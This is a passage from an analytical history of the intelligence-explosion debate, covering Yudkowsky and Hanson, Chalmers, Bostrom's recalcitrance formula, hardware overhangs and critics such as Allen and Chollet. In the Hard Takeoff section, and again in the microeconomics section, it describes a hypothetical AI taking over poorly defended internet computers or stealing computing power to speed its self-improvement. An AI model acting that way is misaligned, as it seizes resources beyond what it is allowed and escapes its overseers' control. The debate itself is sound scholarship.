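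Yudkowsky saw that the analogy with uranium fails in one respect. A pile splits the same kind of atom every time, but an AI cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to keep inventing new ones. If it finds the easy improvements first, m can start above 1 and drop below it, which ends the explosion. Another difficulty, which he did not dwell on, is that a pile with a constant m just above 1 grows exponentially, which is the case k = 1 in the growth equation, not the accelerating case. Its pace also depends on how long a generation lasts. An AI project with an m of 1.0006 and one new generation a year would need more than a thousand years to double its rate of improvement.

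Yudkowsky used "insight" to mean a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did for physics. To illustrate the lack of such knowledge, he imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add 5 to a number, and later the ability to add 6 to odd numbers. They eventually have enough special cases to get by, but never acquire addition in general. One insight can lead to another, but insights do not form a cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's step to get a calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky thought that programmers with insights into intelligence might gain a sudden advantage over programmers without them. Such an insight would be decisive, and the advantage would not require the AI to improve itself.

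Recursion is the hardest of the four to find examples of. Natural selection produced the human brain, people used their brains to work out the scientific method, scientists used the method to understand gravity, and engineers used that understanding to design bridges. But bridges don't in turn improve the brain. If an AI could redesign its own ways of thinking, the product of its work would be a better designer.

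Most feedback between tools and their makers is much weaker. Hanson had asked why Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse and whose team built tools for building better tools, had not taken over the world. Yudkowsky answered that a computer might make people 10 percent better at some problems, but the rest of the work still needed people, so m stayed below 1. He thought the outcome might have been different if each click of the mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point. Hanson thought 10 percent was absurdly low for modern office workers, and Yudkowsky replied that he was counting only the gains that go into making better tools.

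Another reader, Tim Tyler, objected that chip engineers already use computers to design computers. *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a later post by Yudkowsky, proposed testing how much the next generation of chips would slow down if Intel's engineers had only computers from 1998, or speed up if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes. Yudkowsky could not say what would happen, since he did not work at Intel. But this is the right experiment, because it changes the engineers' tools and keeps the engineers the same, which isolates the strength of the feedback.

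Only recursion, then, requires a machine that redesigns its own thinking. Only insight requires a big idea. A cascade needs a lucky arrangement of small steps, and a cycle needs some feedback, which reinvested money can provide. Sudden access to hardware needs none of these. In *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it already has in mind. The AI then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet. If 10,000 times the hardware makes it only ten times as fast, it can make those changes in five years, and every later improvement also runs on all the new machines.

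### What the chimpanzee argument supports

Yudkowsky's best-known evidence for a sudden jump is the difference between humans and chimpanzees, which also involves no recursion. The two species share about 95 percent of their DNA, by his figure, and their brains have much the same parts. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times as large. Yet no one can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, and four chimpanzees working together cannot do what one human can. Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence might be like a machine that becomes far more powerful when someone adds the last gear. If so, AI researchers might go from fairly good programs to astonishing ones with a few final changes.

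He said this was only a light suggestion. The two species split from their common ancestor several million years ago, which left enough time for many complicated adaptations, so the difference could be a cascade and not a last gear. The 95 percent figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the remaining five percent of three billion letters of DNA is 150 million letters. Most of these probably do nothing of interest, but they leave room for many separate improvements. And people can do some things chimpanzees cannot because earlier people wrote down or taught them what they knew. *New report*, a summary of Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the subject, lists how to divide the credit between individual cleverness and accumulated knowledge as a question to settle. The AI researcher Paul Christiano answered the argument differently in 2018. At most, the comparison shows that a modest change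 in design can have large effects. It gives no reason to think that the next change would be as easy to find.

Yudkowsky drew his evidence from the pace of evolution. Natural selection had searched for better brains with roughly constant effort, he argued, and progress had been steady or slightly accelerating. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*. If effort instead grows in proportion to the intelligence already gained, the exponent k in the growth equation is 1 when constant effort would bring steady gains, and greater than 1 when it would bring accelerating gains. This evidence therefore bears on k, the relevant quantity, unlike some of the other evidence in the debate.

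The argument depends heavily on the assumption of constant effort, though. The other apes went through just as many years of natural selection and gained much less intelligence, so selection for intelligence must have varied between lineages. The human lineage may simply have been unusually fortunate. Yudkowsky also acknowledged that intelligent designers might face diminishing returns where blind evolution did not, although he found this contrived.

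Yudkowsky concluded from this that self-improving AI would "either flatline or blow up". A smooth, gradual takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compared to flying through a keyhole. But his own bond example does not fit this claim. Someone who spends the bond's $10 interest every year has received $30 after three years, while someone who reinvests it has wealth that grows exponentially. That growth neither stops nor explodes. Its speed depends on the interest rate, which can take any value, as a commenter on *Hard Takeoff* noted of Yudkowsky's equation. In the growth equation, every k between 0 and 1 also gives growth that slows in percentage terms but never levels off, so a wide range of values would produce a gradual takeoff.

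In the same discussion, Yudkowsky restated the claim as a better argument, about speed. Humans live on a narrow range of timescales, he argued, and there is no reason for an AI's progress to fall within it, so to us it will look either stuck or explosive. A reader named Phil replied that people would do all the early work on the AI, perhaps for many years, and that even afterwards it would rely on them to build its parts. That would keep its progress on a human timescale for a while. Phil was asking only about the first year or decade, but that is when people could still react.

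### Hanson's case for many small improvements

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose tools are good for improving one another. It plans to keep improving them in secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most of the world's industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools improve other tools all the time, he wrote, but these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

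Engelbart came closer to being UberTool than anyone else Hanson knew of. In 1962 he set out a plan for using computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 he showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had the right idea decades early and a skilled team to carry it out. In the early 1970s he lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern tools would have helped Engelbart much, because building useful tools takes "thousands of small insights" from a large community of people who build and use them.

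Hanson thought minds were like this too, and his main evidence was Cyc. He found it plausible that programs mainly lacked facts, as Lenat had said, and that researchers overrated architecture, the overall design of the system. If Lenat was right, a better architecture would not set off an explosion, because the new system would still have to acquire an enormous amount of content. Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky called EURISKO perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, yet dismissed the lesson that Lenat, who built it, had drawn from it.

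Yudkowsky denied that Cyc contained knowledge at all. He proposed replacing every English word in a program with a random symbol and seeing what the program could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as ever, but Cyc would have little left beyond some simple mathematics. Hanson answered that the same treatment would ruin anyone's ability to hold a conversation, and that conversation is a real ability. He was right that the test is unfair to any skill that consists of using words. But Cyc could not hold much of a conversation even with its words intact, and Hanson admitted that it had so far collected only a small fraction of common sense.

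Hanson also drew support from economic history. He identified four times when a new and much faster kind of growth began: with animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million, farming about 10,000 and industry about 200. He estimated from these that the next change would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. This would be an explosion by ordinary standards, but Hanson denied that it would be confined to one project.

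Hanson thought leaks of information were the main reason farming and industry had spread widely instead of leaving one tribe or one factory in charge of everything. The first living things were different, since their descendants seem to have wiped out every trace of any rivals. He expected machine intelligence to be more like industry, in which people copy what works.

Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was extending a trend past the point where its cause would change. All the economic growth since humans appeared had come from human brains running at about the same speed. If engineers thought a million times faster, progress ought to speed up regardless of the earlier trend. Hanson conceded a 25 to 50 percent chance that his series would not continue roughly as it had. That still seems too much confidence to place in a series with four entries, but Yudkowsky had no numbers to offer in place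 of Hanson's.

History was more useful to Hanson as evidence of what causes accelerations. Yudkowsky had said that writing and science were the inventions that changed the pace of human affairs. Hanson replied that few early farmers could write and that writing did little for farming. He thought people had probably settled down once they knew enough small things about plants and animals to live off the land in one place. He guessed that industry came from networks of specialists, which became possible only when the economy was large enough. On this account, no decisive insight caused the rise of farming or industry, two of the greatest accelerations in history. Historians still dispute the causes of both, as Hanson acknowledged, so his account is reasonable but not settled.

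### How large is the largest idea?

These disputes rested on a question about the sizes of useful ideas. Suppose that human-level AI needs software a million times as efficient as today's, which is about 20 doublings. In one world, 2,000 small ideas supply the whole gain, and each raises efficiency by 0.7 percent. A project that is ten ideas ahead of its rivals has a lead of 7 percent. In another world, a single idea supplies ten of the same 20 doublings, and 1,000 small ones supply the rest. Whoever finds the big idea is suddenly a thousand times as efficient as an otherwise equal competitor, and stays ahead as long as the idea remains secret.

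Hanson's term for this was "lumpy design". He listed it, along with unequal resources and slow leaks, among the conditions that let one competitor pull far ahead of the others. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list and added other conditions, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input, which he thought explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. They largely agreed, then, about what would make a sudden local takeoff possible. They disagreed about how lumpy intelligence is, and in 2008 neither had measurements. Researchers began to measure the contributions of individual algorithmic ideas in detail only in the 2020s.

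Yudkowsky usually argued for a big idea and self-sustaining feedback together, but many small ideas could also sustain the feedback. If progress depended on 2,000 small ideas, AI could still take over the research and find them faster and faster, and many companies would speed up together.

### Later rounds and the systems that followed

Hanson restated his case in 2010 with a comparison to cities. The land in and around New York was worth $28 trillion in 2006, mainly because of how people had organised the city, and nobody fully understands why the organisation works. Yet nobody worries, Hanson wrote, that somebody will discover a deep theory of cities, design a far better one, and use the profits to conquer the world, because a good city comes mostly from "getting lots of details right". He thought minds were the same, with too many interlocking parts for anyone to redesign all at once.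 The comparison explains his view well but is not much evidence for it, since Yudkowsky disputed that minds resemble cities in this way.

The two debated in person in 2011. As LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* records, they also exchanged posts in 2017 about AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that had learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for his side because DeepMind had achieved superhuman play with a simple design, without using records of human games. Hanson replied that computer science had long produced simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He saw AlphaGo Zero as another such tool and doubted that it was anywhere near the last one a general intelligence would need.

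Large language models fit neither man's picture well. They contain an enormous amount of knowledge, as Hanson would have expected, but they learned it from ordinary text, and their builders did not need Cyc. Hanson had expected any serious AI project to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, and he had expected programs to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing. The models also differ from Yudkowsky's seed AI. They are neural networks that nobody designed to understand their own code, and most of their abilities lie in billions of learned numbers that neither they nor their builders can read like a program.

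Hanson also thought the first human-level machines would probably be emulations, detailed computer copies of particular human brains, and guessed these would take two to six decades. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* points out that machine learning has since progressed much faster than brain copying, which makes emulations less likely to come first.

Yudkowsky has claimed a clear victory. Longterm Wiki quotes him as saying that Hanson did not expect something like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to exist, because Hanson thought developers would train separate systems for many specific fields. Yudkowsky has a good case on this point. One training method produced a model that could translate, write programs and answer questions about history, which Hanson's prediction of many modest tools would not lead one to expect. But the post *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* went through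 the predictions one at a time and judged that Hanson had done slightly better. A reader commenting on the post suspected that it interpreted some of the predictions in ways Hanson would not have accepted.

Hanson has so far been more accurate about the "local" part of Yudkowsky's forecast. Large companies with thousands of staff built the leading models, several of them reached similar abilities within months of one another, and much of the improvement came from spending more on training. No small, unknown team has used one idea to get far ahead of everyone else. The "fast" part is harder to judge, because Yudkowsky expected the real explosion when an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. Phil replied in 2008 that if nothing exploded until an AI could rewrite the standard textbook, people might have years or decades of warning, and they have already had years.

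Yudkowsky's boldest guess from 2008, by far, was that a mind about as capable as a human one could run on a desktop computer of the time, or maybe even one from 1996, if its designer knew how to write it. He called this a rough estimate with no real numbers behind it. Companies now run their best models in data centres, on hardware with the computing power of a great many 2008 desktops. If he was right, AI research is still missing a very big insight.

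## 2010 to 2014: The premises spelled out by Chalmers, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

In 2008 Yudkowsky and Hanson had argued largely by analogy. Over the next few years, three authors tried to state exactly what must be true for an intelligence explosion to happen. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, began by defining three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

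1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using the abilities they have, such as a war or a ban.

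Chalmers argued for the first premise in two ways. He said that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to copy how it works in a computer. He also said that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers who can think ahead should be able to produce it much faster. Neither argument shows how to do it. Chalmers thought software was the biggest bottleneck, because "we have to find the right algorithms" and nobody had come close. An undiscovered idea could therefore play a large part, but only in the first premise, before any feedback has started.

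Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at it doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain has the same problem, because a more exact copy is no more intelligent than the original. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution are probably extendible. An insight that made brain copying possible could therefore produce human-level AI without giving researchers a way to build more intelligent systems, though Chalmers expected the copies to help them find one.

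### The proportionality premise

The third premise spells out the steps in Good's argument. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. If it is the best machine they can design, it should be able to design one 10 percent better than itself. The new machine can then do the same. If AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence, one of the figures Chalmers uses, the series reaches that level in 49 generations.

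Each step relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He considered this the most crucial assumption in the argument and perhaps the best place to attack it. It only has to hold for one family of designs over 49 generations. But if each gain is only half the last, the series soon levels off, a possibility Good's argument left open. Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on the paper and was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on this premise. The philosopher David Thorstad eventually did, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*.

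Chalmers's defence of the premise is thin. He pointed out that a fairly small difference in design ability, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, can determine whether someone designs a computer or "nothing of importance". Like the comparison with chimpanzees, this shows at most that a small gain can have a large result once, but the premise requires this to happen at every step.

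Even if the premise is true, it implies nothing about speed. If each redesign takes two years, 49 generations take 98 years, which is too long to count as "soon after". Chalmers gets the speed from a second assumption, that the machines also run on faster and faster hardware. In his example, each new machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer and twice as fast, so the redesigns take two years, one year, six months and so on, and infinitely many fit into four years. Infinitely many redesigns are physically impossible, but the speed of the explosion doesn't depend on them. If the doubling stopped after ten generations, at about a thousand times the original speed, all 49 would still take little more than four years. Most of the explosion in this example comes from faster thinking, and the example assumes that redesigning a machine takes nothing but thinking.

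Chalmers also saw that the premise, like the value of k, depends on the scale used for intelligence, so he offered a version that doesn't refer to intelligence. It applies to any ability, such as programming, if having more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. If programming meets this condition, programming ability would explode, and other abilities would increase to the extent that they correlate with it. Chalmers left open whether ability in science or peacemaking does.

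Chalmers thought that if anything stopped an intelligence explosion, it would most likely be that people, or the machines themselves, did not want one. When he discussed this at West Point, the US military academy, cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent such machines from being built, because doing so would make a foreign power more likely to build them first.

### What reinvested thought returns

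Chalmers had asked whether each machine could design a better one. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked how much better each new machine would be and how much work the improvement would take. He called this relationship the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computers, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which increase the thinking it can do. Yudkowsky compared this to a business reinvesting its profits, and sketched three outcomes.

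In the first, the "intelligence fizzle", most problems need exponentially more computing for each gain. Suppose an AI puts 1,000 units of work into improving itself and gets back the natural logarithm of that, 6.908 units. If it adds those to the 1,000 and tries again, it gets 6.915, and a third attempt also gives 6.915. In this world engineers could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of them would achieve little more than one, and ordinary people would be cheaper.

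The second outcome is "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, with clever people reinvesting what they produce. In this scenario, AI gradually raises the growth rate as it takes over more of the work, and no single machine matters much. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson had not confirmed it.

The third is the explosion. Yudkowsky's argument for it builds on his earlier point about recursion, that people have never been able to use the gains from their inventions to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, but an AI could. If human growth has been exponential without that ability, he reasoned, an AI's growth should be much faster.

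Yudkowsky also used Fermi's reactor again, to show how much the speed of growth depends on the delay before returns arrive. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons from splitting uranium come late, from the further breakdown of the fragments. Fermi's pile needed these late neutrons to keep going, which is why it took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had given the same multiplication factor of 1.0006 on their own, the pile would have doubled every tenth of a second. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories is like Fermi's pile, while one that can rewrite its software, or rent or steal more computers, gets its returns promptly. This distinction has held up well, and it explains why later authors were so interested in explosions driven by software alone.

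His evidence about the size of the returns is less convincing. As in 2008, he observed that later steps towards the modern human brain did not take ten times as long as earlier ones, though he now called his short version of this argument "incredibly oversimplified". If selection was roughly constant, as the argument assumes, this counts against the fizzle, in which equal gains should have needed exponentially more selection. It is much weaker evidence that an AI's returns would be large enough for an explosion.

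The evidence from computers is mixed. As computing power grows exponentially, a fixed chess program searches steadily more moves ahead and its rating rises in a roughly straight line, which looks like the fizzle. But Yudkowsky noted that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than chess hardware, so hardware was not the only thing to invest in. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power per dollar every 18 months or so, is compatible with diminishing returns because chip makers have also put in more and more resources, as Ben Hoffman points out in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*.

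Yudkowsky left these questions open. He wrote that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it would be to improve a general AI, with more resources or with better algorithms, so Fermi-style calculations were out of reach. He also didn't expect anyone to work out when an explosion would happen. He wanted each side to write down its curve of returns and the historical observations that would prove it wrong. This was a better programme than trading analogies, and by proposing it he admitted that the 2008 debate had lacked one.

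### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, put the same question into a single line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or the system itself put into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Bostrom gave no units for either, so the formula is closer to a definition than a theory. But it shows that growth can speed up either because more effort goes in or because the next step gets easier, two causes that people often confuse.

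Bostrom expected effort to increase in two phases. At first people do most of the work, and a promising machine attracts more researchers and money. The second phase begins at what he calls the crossover, when the system itself does most of the work. Ordinary projects are far from that point. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 percent faster. If staff spend 0.5 percent of their time searching, the faster engine saves them 0.05 percent of their time on the next improvement.

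To see what the formula implies, measure intelligence I so that one human researcher counts as 1. Nine people work on a machine with I = 1, and it works on itself too, so optimization power is I + 9. Recalcitrance starts at 10, meaning that ten researcher-years raise I by one unit. The machine therefore improves by one unit a year at the start, and the crossover comes at I = 9. What happens next depends on recalcitrance:

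| Recalcitrance as I rises | Years to the crossover | Years to I = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| falls (10/I) | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| stays at 10 | 5.9 | 24 |
| rises (10 × I) | 27 | 775 |

Bostrom considered the first two cases. If recalcitrance falls, the formula reaches infinity soon after the last date in the table. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth becomes exponential, doubling about every seven years in this example, which is the case k = 1 in the growth equation. Bostrom thought that the doubling time might be seconds for a machine improving at electronic speed, and exponential growth at that pace would be a fast takeoff.

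The third case comes from Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*. If each improvement gets harder in step with the machine's intelligence, the two effects cancel and progress becomes roughly linear. Benthall was unfair to write that Bostrom had not mentioned rising recalcitrance, because Bostrom expected it to fall when people first copied a human brain, then perhaps to rise again once they had used up the easy gains. But Benthall did find the argument's weak point, which is that the formula favours an explosion only if recalcitrance stays fairly low all the way from the crossover to superintelligence. *Superintelligence 6* lists this among the unstated assumptions of the book's chapter.

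### The leap past the human level

Bostrom also considered how one decisive insight could affect recalcitrance near the human level. If human-level AI is delayed because one key insight long eludes programmers, he wrote, then once they find it the AI might "leapfrog from below to radically above human level". Elsewhere in the chapter he compared AI research to a search through dense jungle, in which a breakthrough may suddenly reveal that the finish is only a few steps away.

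Recalcitrance would be low at that moment because of the work done in the years before it. Suppose researchers spend ten years improving everything except the missing piece. They get faster chips, more data and better components, but the machine still does nothing useful, so each year of effort seems to add no intelligence and recalcitrance looks enormous. Then someone supplies the missing piece with a month's work, and ten years of improvements take effect together. For that month recalcitrance is tiny. Averaged over the whole period, though, it is much higher, because the gain took ten years of work plus that month. The insight puts the accumulated work to use, which can happen only once.

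*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) describes the same possibility as having no runway. In this scenario, one "keystone" discovery, perhaps in mathematics or neuroscience and almost free to implement, activates existing systems. Until that discovery, nobody can plan how to reach AGI, so a government could not make it arrive much sooner by spending as it did on the atomic bomb. There would therefore be little warning.

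Bostrom offered a second route to a sudden rise. A machine might have a specialised part and a general-purpose part, and use whichever gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised part scores a constant 50 while the general part starts at 5 and doubles every year. The machine scores 50 for three years, then 80, then 160. As a comment on *Superintelligence 6* points out, recalcitrance was low all along and observers mistook it for high. Anyone who tested the general part separately would have seen the rise coming. If a machine instead lacks an insight and can do nothing testable without it, researchers cannot make that check.

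Bostrom never said how likely the key-insight case was. In an earlier chapter he noted that a problem that looks hopelessly complicated sometimes has a surprisingly simple solution, but that the reverse is probably more common. According to the same comment on *Superintelligence 6*, people could imagine one last missing insight for any project, but this seldom comes true on a large scale. Intelligence would have to be an exception for the key-insight case to hold, and Bostrom gave no reason to think it is.

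### Hardware and content left waiting

An overhang is a stock of earlier work that an insight can put to use. The fullest argument about hardware overhangs is in Shulman and Sandberg's *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010). Solomonoff, Vinge and others had forecast, in some form, that computers as powerful as the brain would soon be cheap, that the software would follow within two decades, and that human-level AI would therefore arrive before 2060. Critics had answered that good hardware does not produce good software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what would follow if the critics were right.

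Sandberg summarised the answer in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If the software is easy to write, the first human-level AI will arrive as soon as anyone can afford the hardware. It will use nearly all of its builders' computing power, so the explosion can at first go no faster than chips improve. If the software is hard to write, the first AI will have far more hardware available than it needs, as Vinge had expected.

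Suppose that a computer able to run one human-level AI costs $10 million, that its builders have only that much, and that the price halves every 18 months. If the software is ready now, they can run one copy and could afford two in 18 months. If the software takes another 15 years, they can run 1,024 copies on the first day, and if it takes 30 years, about a million. Whether this amounts to an explosion depends on the comparison. In a field of 10,000 human researchers, 1,024 copies working at human speed would add about a tenth to the workforce, while a million would make it roughly a hundred times as large.

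But Sandberg's reason for software being slow to develop also implies a weaker explosion. He suspected that AI research depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so that 10,000 people working for a year probably could not do what 1,000 could do in ten. He noted that a billionfold increase in hardware since 1970 and a twentyfold increase in the number of people in computer science had not made machines correspondingly more intelligent. If extra researchers help so little, the benefit from a million extra copies of an AI will also be less than proportional to their number.

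Running the copies faster would avoid part of the problem. If the program can divide its work among many processors, the hardware for a million copies could instead run a thousand copies at a thousand times human speed. Salamon (2011) listed this possibility among the reasons to expect a rapid transition once human-level AI exists. Each copy could then do a thousand years of thinking in one year. The experiments, which were the other half of Sandberg's bottleneck, would still take just as long.

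A system could also become more capable, without any improvement in its algorithms, by absorbing content that already exists. Bostrom imagined a system that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old child but as fast as the web-reading programs of his day. It thinks faster and remembers more than an adult but knows much less, so it might start out at about human level overall. In his scenario, it masters everything in the Library of Congress within a few weeks. A person who reads a book a day would need about 27,000 years to read ten million books, while a thousand copies of a system reading a thousand times as fast would need ten days. The copies would also have to pool what they learned, which is not trivial.

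Sandberg concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for an explosion that comes late but builds up smoothly. That is too strong, because the software could be hard to develop simply because it needs a thousand separate ideas, each of which makes some use of the hardware available at the time. Human-level AI would then arrive late, with little unused hardware.

### What has to be in place

Bostrom's leap therefore depends on more than a missing insight. Everything else the machine needs must already be in place and fit the new idea. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, explains why this is a lot to require. When the parts of a problem are complements, each of little use without the others, solving one usually just exposes the next bottleneck. Suppose a machine performs only as well as its weakest part, and three of its parts are rated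 100 and the fourth is rated 1. Raising the fourth to 100 raises the machine's performance from 1 to 100. But if one of the other parts is rated 3, the same fix raises performance only to 3.

Researchers have little reason to bring three parts up to 100 while the fourth holds the machine at 1, and little chance to test whether those parts would work together. The most plausible overhangs are things people made for other purposes, such as the computers companies bought to run offices and games, and the text people put on the internet for others to read. Algorithms for improving a machine that nobody can yet build are much less likely to exist already. Bostrom thought an overhang of algorithms was possible but perhaps less likely than the other kinds.

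The leap also requires that no partial version of the insight is worth using. Suppose an idea makes AI a thousand times as efficient and has four components. If the first component alone gives a factor of 5.6, someone will use it, others will copy it, and the next component will multiply an already better system by another 5.6. The thousandfold gain then arrives in four steps, perhaps years apart. For it to arrive all at once, three of the four components must give no gain on their own.

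In 2014, a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* applied this point to Bostrom's speed-reader, asking why a human-level AI that could read so fast would not have read most of the internet already, while it was still a stupid AI learning to read. Large language models later developed in roughly this way. Developers trained them on much of the internet's text while the models were still far below human level at most things, so the models gained from it gradually. Someone replied to the comment that the right algorithm might be so unlike earlier methods that it would not work at all until it suddenly did, but conceded that someone would then have to explain why reading, or thinking, should be all or nothing.

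Language models have used up much of the overhang for their own kind of AI, but not necessarily for other kinds. A new paradigm that could do nothing useful until it was nearly complete would have today's data centres and the whole internet available from the start. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes later applied Bostrom's formula to such a case.

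## 2011 to 2024: The objection that research gets harder

Bostrom's formula favours an explosion only if improvements stay fairly easy to find. Critics have mostly disputed that condition, arguing from the history of human science. In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an essay answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity around 2045. Kurzweil relied on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which holds that information technology keeps improving exponentially.

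Allen and Greaves replied that faster computers were not enough, because somebody also has to write the software. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out the three routes they considered: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely to succeed by 2045, largely because of what they called the "complexity brake". The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to describe it, so progress slows as understanding grows.

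Kurzweil answered in the same magazine, and *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes both sides. Allen had said that laws like Kurzweil's work until they don't. Kurzweil thought this confused a single paradigm with the longer trend in computing. In the 1950s engineers improved computers by shrinking vacuum tubes, and as that approach neared its limit, pressure grew to find another. He compared the overall trend to a gas, which behaves regularly although nobody can predict where any one particle will go. The comparison is weak, because a gas has an enormous number of particles to average over and computing has had only a handful of paradigms.

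His better argument was about the size of the brain's design. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, but its design has to fit in the genome, which by his estimate holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. Experience adds a great deal, but an AI can learn from experience too. This argument limits how complicated the basic design of a mind has to be, but not how hard it is to find, just as a ten-digit code is short but can take up to ten billion guesses.

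Allen and Greaves wrongly thought that AI software first required a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Developers have since built large language models without one. Their argument about timing was stronger. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reprints, Allen and Greaves wrote that "unpredictable flashes of insight" punctuate the slow work of science and that major breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted". That is a good reason to distrust Kurzweil's date, but it also means that nobody can rule out a breakthrough before 2045.

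### Chollet on environments and the pace of science

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, challenged the idea of an explosion itself in his November 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. His website now lists it as *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. He argued that improving the brain alone cannot make a mind arbitrarily intelligent, because intelligence also depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture full of tools. He pointed out that exceptionally clever people do not take over the world. He also wrote that no single person could build a superhuman AI and no single AI could build a better one, because that work takes a whole civilisation.

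He also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he had co-founded. The theorem gives equal weight to every possible world, including those where the past is no guide to the future. Yudkowsky's example was a rule for predicting a coin, which says that after M heads and N tails, the probability of heads is (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). After 150 heads and 75 tails, this gives about two thirds. The rule doesn't help with a fair coin, but its estimate will approach the true odds of a biased one, whichever side the coin favors. In a world with regularities, some learners are more general than others, and the theorem sets no useful limit on them.

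Yudkowsky pointed to AlphaGo Zero in response to the argument that intelligence needs an environment. Human Go players learn from masters and many recorded games, yet the program surpassed them after three days of playing against itself. This refutes the general claim that a mind cannot surpass the culture around it. It is weaker evidence about AI research, because Go has exact rules and a clear winner. A Go program can therefore generate its own experience cheaply, while a researcher testing a new training method has to pay for the chips and wait for the result.

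In reply to Chollet's point about civilisation, Yudkowsky also cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. An AI may therefore not need the brainpower of a whole research community to outdo it, which partly fills the gap in Good's argument between beating each researcher and beating all of them together. The game is also a reason not to count a million copies of an AI as a million researchers, unless the copies cooperate much better than people do.

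Chollet's most serious argument was that science improves itself, yet progresses only linearly. He held that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950, although the resources going into science had grown exponentially. Yudkowsky broadly agreed about recent history but blamed human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hamper a single AI. He also cited the exponential growth of the world economy. Neither reply settles much, since he offered no evidence about the bureaucracies, and the economy has grown partly because more people and machines have gone into it.

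The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017), in *on the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, agreed with Chollet that intelligence alone seldom explains a person's influence. But he thought science had been accelerating, because its products help to make more science. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. His view of the pace contradicts Chollet's, but physics has no agreed unit of progress that could settle the disagreement.

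Chollet has since co-founded the AI company Ndea and ARC Prize, which runs tests of abstract reasoning. He says his main interest is algorithms that can form abstractions by themselves, which he equates with general intelligence. So one of the best-known critics of the intelligence explosion is looking for what may be a missing idea. This is consistent with his criticism, because such an idea could make AI far more capable without starting a self-reinforcing process.

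His view still has support. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) cite him among the main critics. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. They had invited 182 people, so those who agreed to talk may not be typical.

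### What falling research productivity shows

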